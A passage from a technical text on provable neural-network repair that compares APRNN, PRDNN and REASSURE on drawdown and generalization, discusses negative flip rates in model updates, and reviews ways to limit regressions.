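A repair's effect on inputs outside the specification can be good or bad, depending on their correct labels. A repair that raises the score for "7" on one foggy 7 will probably raise it on other foggy 7s, which is generalization. It will also raise that score on a foggy 1 with similar features, which may turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The weights don't record which of these inputs are really 7s.

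A patch that is zero outside one linear region leaves the network's outputs there unchanged, so it neither helps nor harms other inputs. Repairs that do affect other inputs vary greatly in how much they help and harm. Tao and colleagues used APRNN to repair a digit classifier with GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers. Repairing one foggy digit raised accuracy on other foggy digits by 1.4 points and lowered accuracy on clean digits by 0.05. Repairing 100 raised foggy accuracy by 13.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 42.2. A ReLU network of the same size gained 31.5 points on foggy digits and lost 1.3 on clean ones, so a repair can generalize without lowering clean accuracy that much.

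### APRNN, PRDNN and REASSURE compared

Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with REASSURE and with their own GPU reimplementation of PRDNN, Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool for decoupled repair. In the first test, they repaired three fully connected classifiers to classify 100 foggy digits correctly. They measured drawdown on 10,000 clean digits and generalization on 9,000 other foggy ones.

| Layers × units per hidden layer | Tool | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
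|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | APRNN | 1.28% | 31.53% | 5 s |
| 3 × 100 | PRDNN | 2.13% | 23.34% | 187 s |
| 3 × 100 | REASSURE | 0% | 0% | 490 s |
| 9 × 100 | APRNN | 2.72% | 19.13% | 92 s |
| 9 × 100 | PRDNN | 9.55% | 9.18% | 11 s |
| 9 × 100 | REASSURE | 0% | 0% | 1,503 s |
| 9 × 200 | APRNN | 1.38% | 24.69% | 372 s |
| 9 × 200 | PRDNN | 3.92% | 6.55% | 15 s |
| 9 × 200 | REASSURE | 0% | 0% | 15,356 s |

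APRNN did better than PRDNN on both accuracy measures in all three networks but was slower in two. The two tools started from the same layer only in the 9 × 100 network, so the choice of layer may explain part of the difference in the others.

The remaining tests were less even, because PRDNN and REASSURE could not handle the full specifications. Tao and colleagues gave them samples instead.

| Task | Tool and repair set | Drawdown | Generalization | Time |
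|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, foggy photographs | APRNN, 50 images | 1.32% | 19.0% | 2,666 s |
| VGG19, foggy photographs | APRNN, 50 images | 0.02% | 23.0% | 1,918 s |
| ResNet152, unaltered hard photographs | APRNN, 50 images | 1.33% | – | 2,935 s |
| VGG19, unaltered hard photographs | APRNN, 50 images | 0.72% | – | 3,671 s |
| Rotated foggy 8s | APRNN, five whole regions | −0.07% | 61.0% | 59 s |
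| Rotated foggy 8s | PRDNN, 3,187 flat pieces | −0.07% | 54.0% | 3,834 s |
| Rotated foggy 8s | APRNN, 500 points | 0% | 48.9% | 88 s |
| Rotated foggy 8s | REASSURE, 500 points | 0% | 0% | 9,958 s |
| ACAS Xu | APRNN, 24 whole boxes | 0.60% | 100% | 56 s |
| ACAS Xu | PRDNN, 1,368 points | 0.45% | 92.6% | 848 s |

PRDNN ran out of memory on all four photograph tasks, and Tao and colleagues report no REASSURE results for photographs or ACAS Xu. On ACAS Xu, the specification required five safety properties and the same advice at every point within a box. Drawdown on this task is the share of 284 million previously safe points that became unsafe. PRDNN made fewer of them unsafe than APRNN did, about 1.3 million compared with 1.7 million, but its network still violated the specification.

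Some of the generalization tests are easy. The test set for the photographs contains the same 50 images with four other amounts of fog, and the test set for the rotated digits contains only 8s. A network that classified every foggy digit as an 8 would get a perfect score on the digit test, and the drawdown test would not reveal the problem because its digits are clean.

Each tool did best in its own developers' paper. Fu and Li, who developed REASSURE, emphasised how little the network changed outside the repaired region, a measure on which any local patch is bound to do well. Tao and colleagues also tested generalization, which a local patch is bound to do badly on. Both sets of results can be right, since a user who wants to remove one fault and change nothing else needs a different tool from one who wants better performance in fog.

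### Counting broken predictions

Drawdown is a net figure, so a repair that breaks 100 predictions and fixes 100 others in the same test set has zero drawdown. In the test with rotated 8s, a drawdown of −0.07% means that the repaired network classified seven more of the 10,000 clean digits correctly than the original network did. The repair could have fixed seven predictions and broken none, or fixed 507 and broken 500.

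Research on model updates uses a more direct measure. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (*Positive-Congruent Training*, 2020) define the negative flip rate as the share of test inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. Drawdown is this rate minus the share of inputs that change from wrong to right. They compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one with the other would therefore turn about 5.2% of all predictions from right to wrong with no change in accuracy.

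Updates to language models have the same effect. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge how well documents match a search query. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better overall than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older version had judged correctly.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether signals such as the new model's confidence and its disagreement with the old one could predict which answers an update would break. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of disagreement more often improved predictions for harder mathematics and code. The old model's low confidence did not fully explain the broken answers, so protecting only low-confidence inputs would miss some of them.

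Reported rates also have different denominators. Yan and colleagues divide by all test inputs, while Sheng and Lu divide by the inputs the old model got right, as *RepTran* (2026) does for its break rate. For a network that is 65% accurate, the second method gives a rate about one and a half times as high.

### A comparison by outsiders

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo et al., 2025) tested 16 methods on five image tasks and counted the predictions that were right before repair and wrong after it. The study used separate images for repair, for choosing the best version and for the final test, and ran every method three times. The tested methods included REASSURE, 3M-DNN, Arachne and CARE. The study's survey also lists PRDNN and APRNN, but it did not test them.

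| What the method changes | Wrong test answers corrected | Test images newly wrong | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, mostly by retraining | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Chosen layers (REASSURE and 3M-DNN) | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |
| Chosen neurons or weights | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |

These averages don't all cover the same tasks, because REASSURE needs several fully connected layers in a row and so ran on only two of the five. The averages also make whole-network methods look better than they are, because the study gives no figures for runs that lowered accuracy by more than 10%.

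A nearly unchanged accuracy figure can hide many new errors. On a version of CIFAR-10 with some images in grey, the original network was 65.5% accurate. Editable Training, the method that prepares a network for later edits, corrected 36.49% of the network's errors, or about 1,260 of the 10,000 test images. But it also made the network misclassify about 1,240 images it had previously got right, so accuracy hardly changed. A method called GenMuNN introduced almost no new errors, but it corrected none on four of the five tasks.

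Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and task corrected more than 5% of the errors without losing accuracy, and 10 of these changed the whole network. The study measured only generalization to test images and omitted the tools that had generalized best in their developers' own tests, so its results do not show how well provable repair could perform.

### Ways to limit the harm

**Choosing the layer.** Repairing later layers was usually safer in Sotoudeh and Thakur's SqueezeNet test but not in their digit classifier, so it is best to repair each layer separately and compare the results on held-out ordinary inputs. With 752 photographs, repairing all ten SqueezeNet layers in parallel would take 86 minutes. The final drawdown should then be measured on fresh inputs, because the chosen layer may have done well on the first set by chance.

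Adding correct inputs to the specification protects them but can move the damage to other inputs. Suppose the small network must also keep y(2) at −1. The smallest decoupled repair then has s = 0.6, t = −1 and r = 3.2, so the total weight change rises from 1.733 to 4.8. The output just to the right of x = 1 moves from −1 to 0.6, further than any output moved without this requirement.

Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, used a simplified version of NeuRecover, a search method, to repair a classifier of car images at Fujitsu. Doubling the sample of correct images from 500 to 1,000 broke more predictions. They suggest this happened because their score uses the share of correct images preserved, so each broken image counted half as much. A linear program avoids this dilution because each protected input is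 a separate constraint, but too many constraints can leave it with no solution.

When Nakagawa and colleagues tried to prevent every broken prediction in both the training and test data, the search repaired very few images, sometimes one or none.

On the digit task, Sotoudeh and Thakur's cautious fine-tuning, which penalises change, lowered accuracy on clean images by at most 1.9 percentage points, but the resulting networks classified only 56% to 71% of the repair points correctly. Its held-out examples came from the repair set, so they could be used to detect overfitting but not damage to performance on ordinary inputs.

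Yan and colleagues penalised differences from the old model's outputs instead, with extra weight on examples the old model got right. When they retrained a network of the same design on ImageNet photographs, this cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, and the error rate rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Giving those examples more weight in the ordinary loss reduced the negative flip rate only to 5.72%. In a decoupled network, a similar penalty would fit into the linear program, because the output change at every held-out input is linear in Δ.

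**Combining the old and new networks.** In tests by You and colleagues, averaging the two networks' confidence or combining their votes reduced the side effects. In provable repair, however, the old network can override the new one on inputs that the repair corrected, so the combined system would need its own proof.

### Whether theory can predict generalization

None of the theorems behind these three tools predicts how much a repair will improve accuracy on similar inputs. REASSURE's guarantee applies only within the repaired linear region. The formula J·Δ gives the exact change in output for any input, but doesn't determine whether that change is an improvement.

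Standard statistical guarantees for learning assume that the training examples are a random sample of the inputs that matter. A repair set is usually a collection of failures, often of one kind, so those guarantees don't apply directly.

Statistical testing can estimate a network's accuracy after repair. If the test uses 9,000 randomly drawn foggy digits that played no part in the repair, the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy on such digits, with 95% confidence. This holds for any repair method, but only for inputs from the same source, so it does not cover a different kind of fog.
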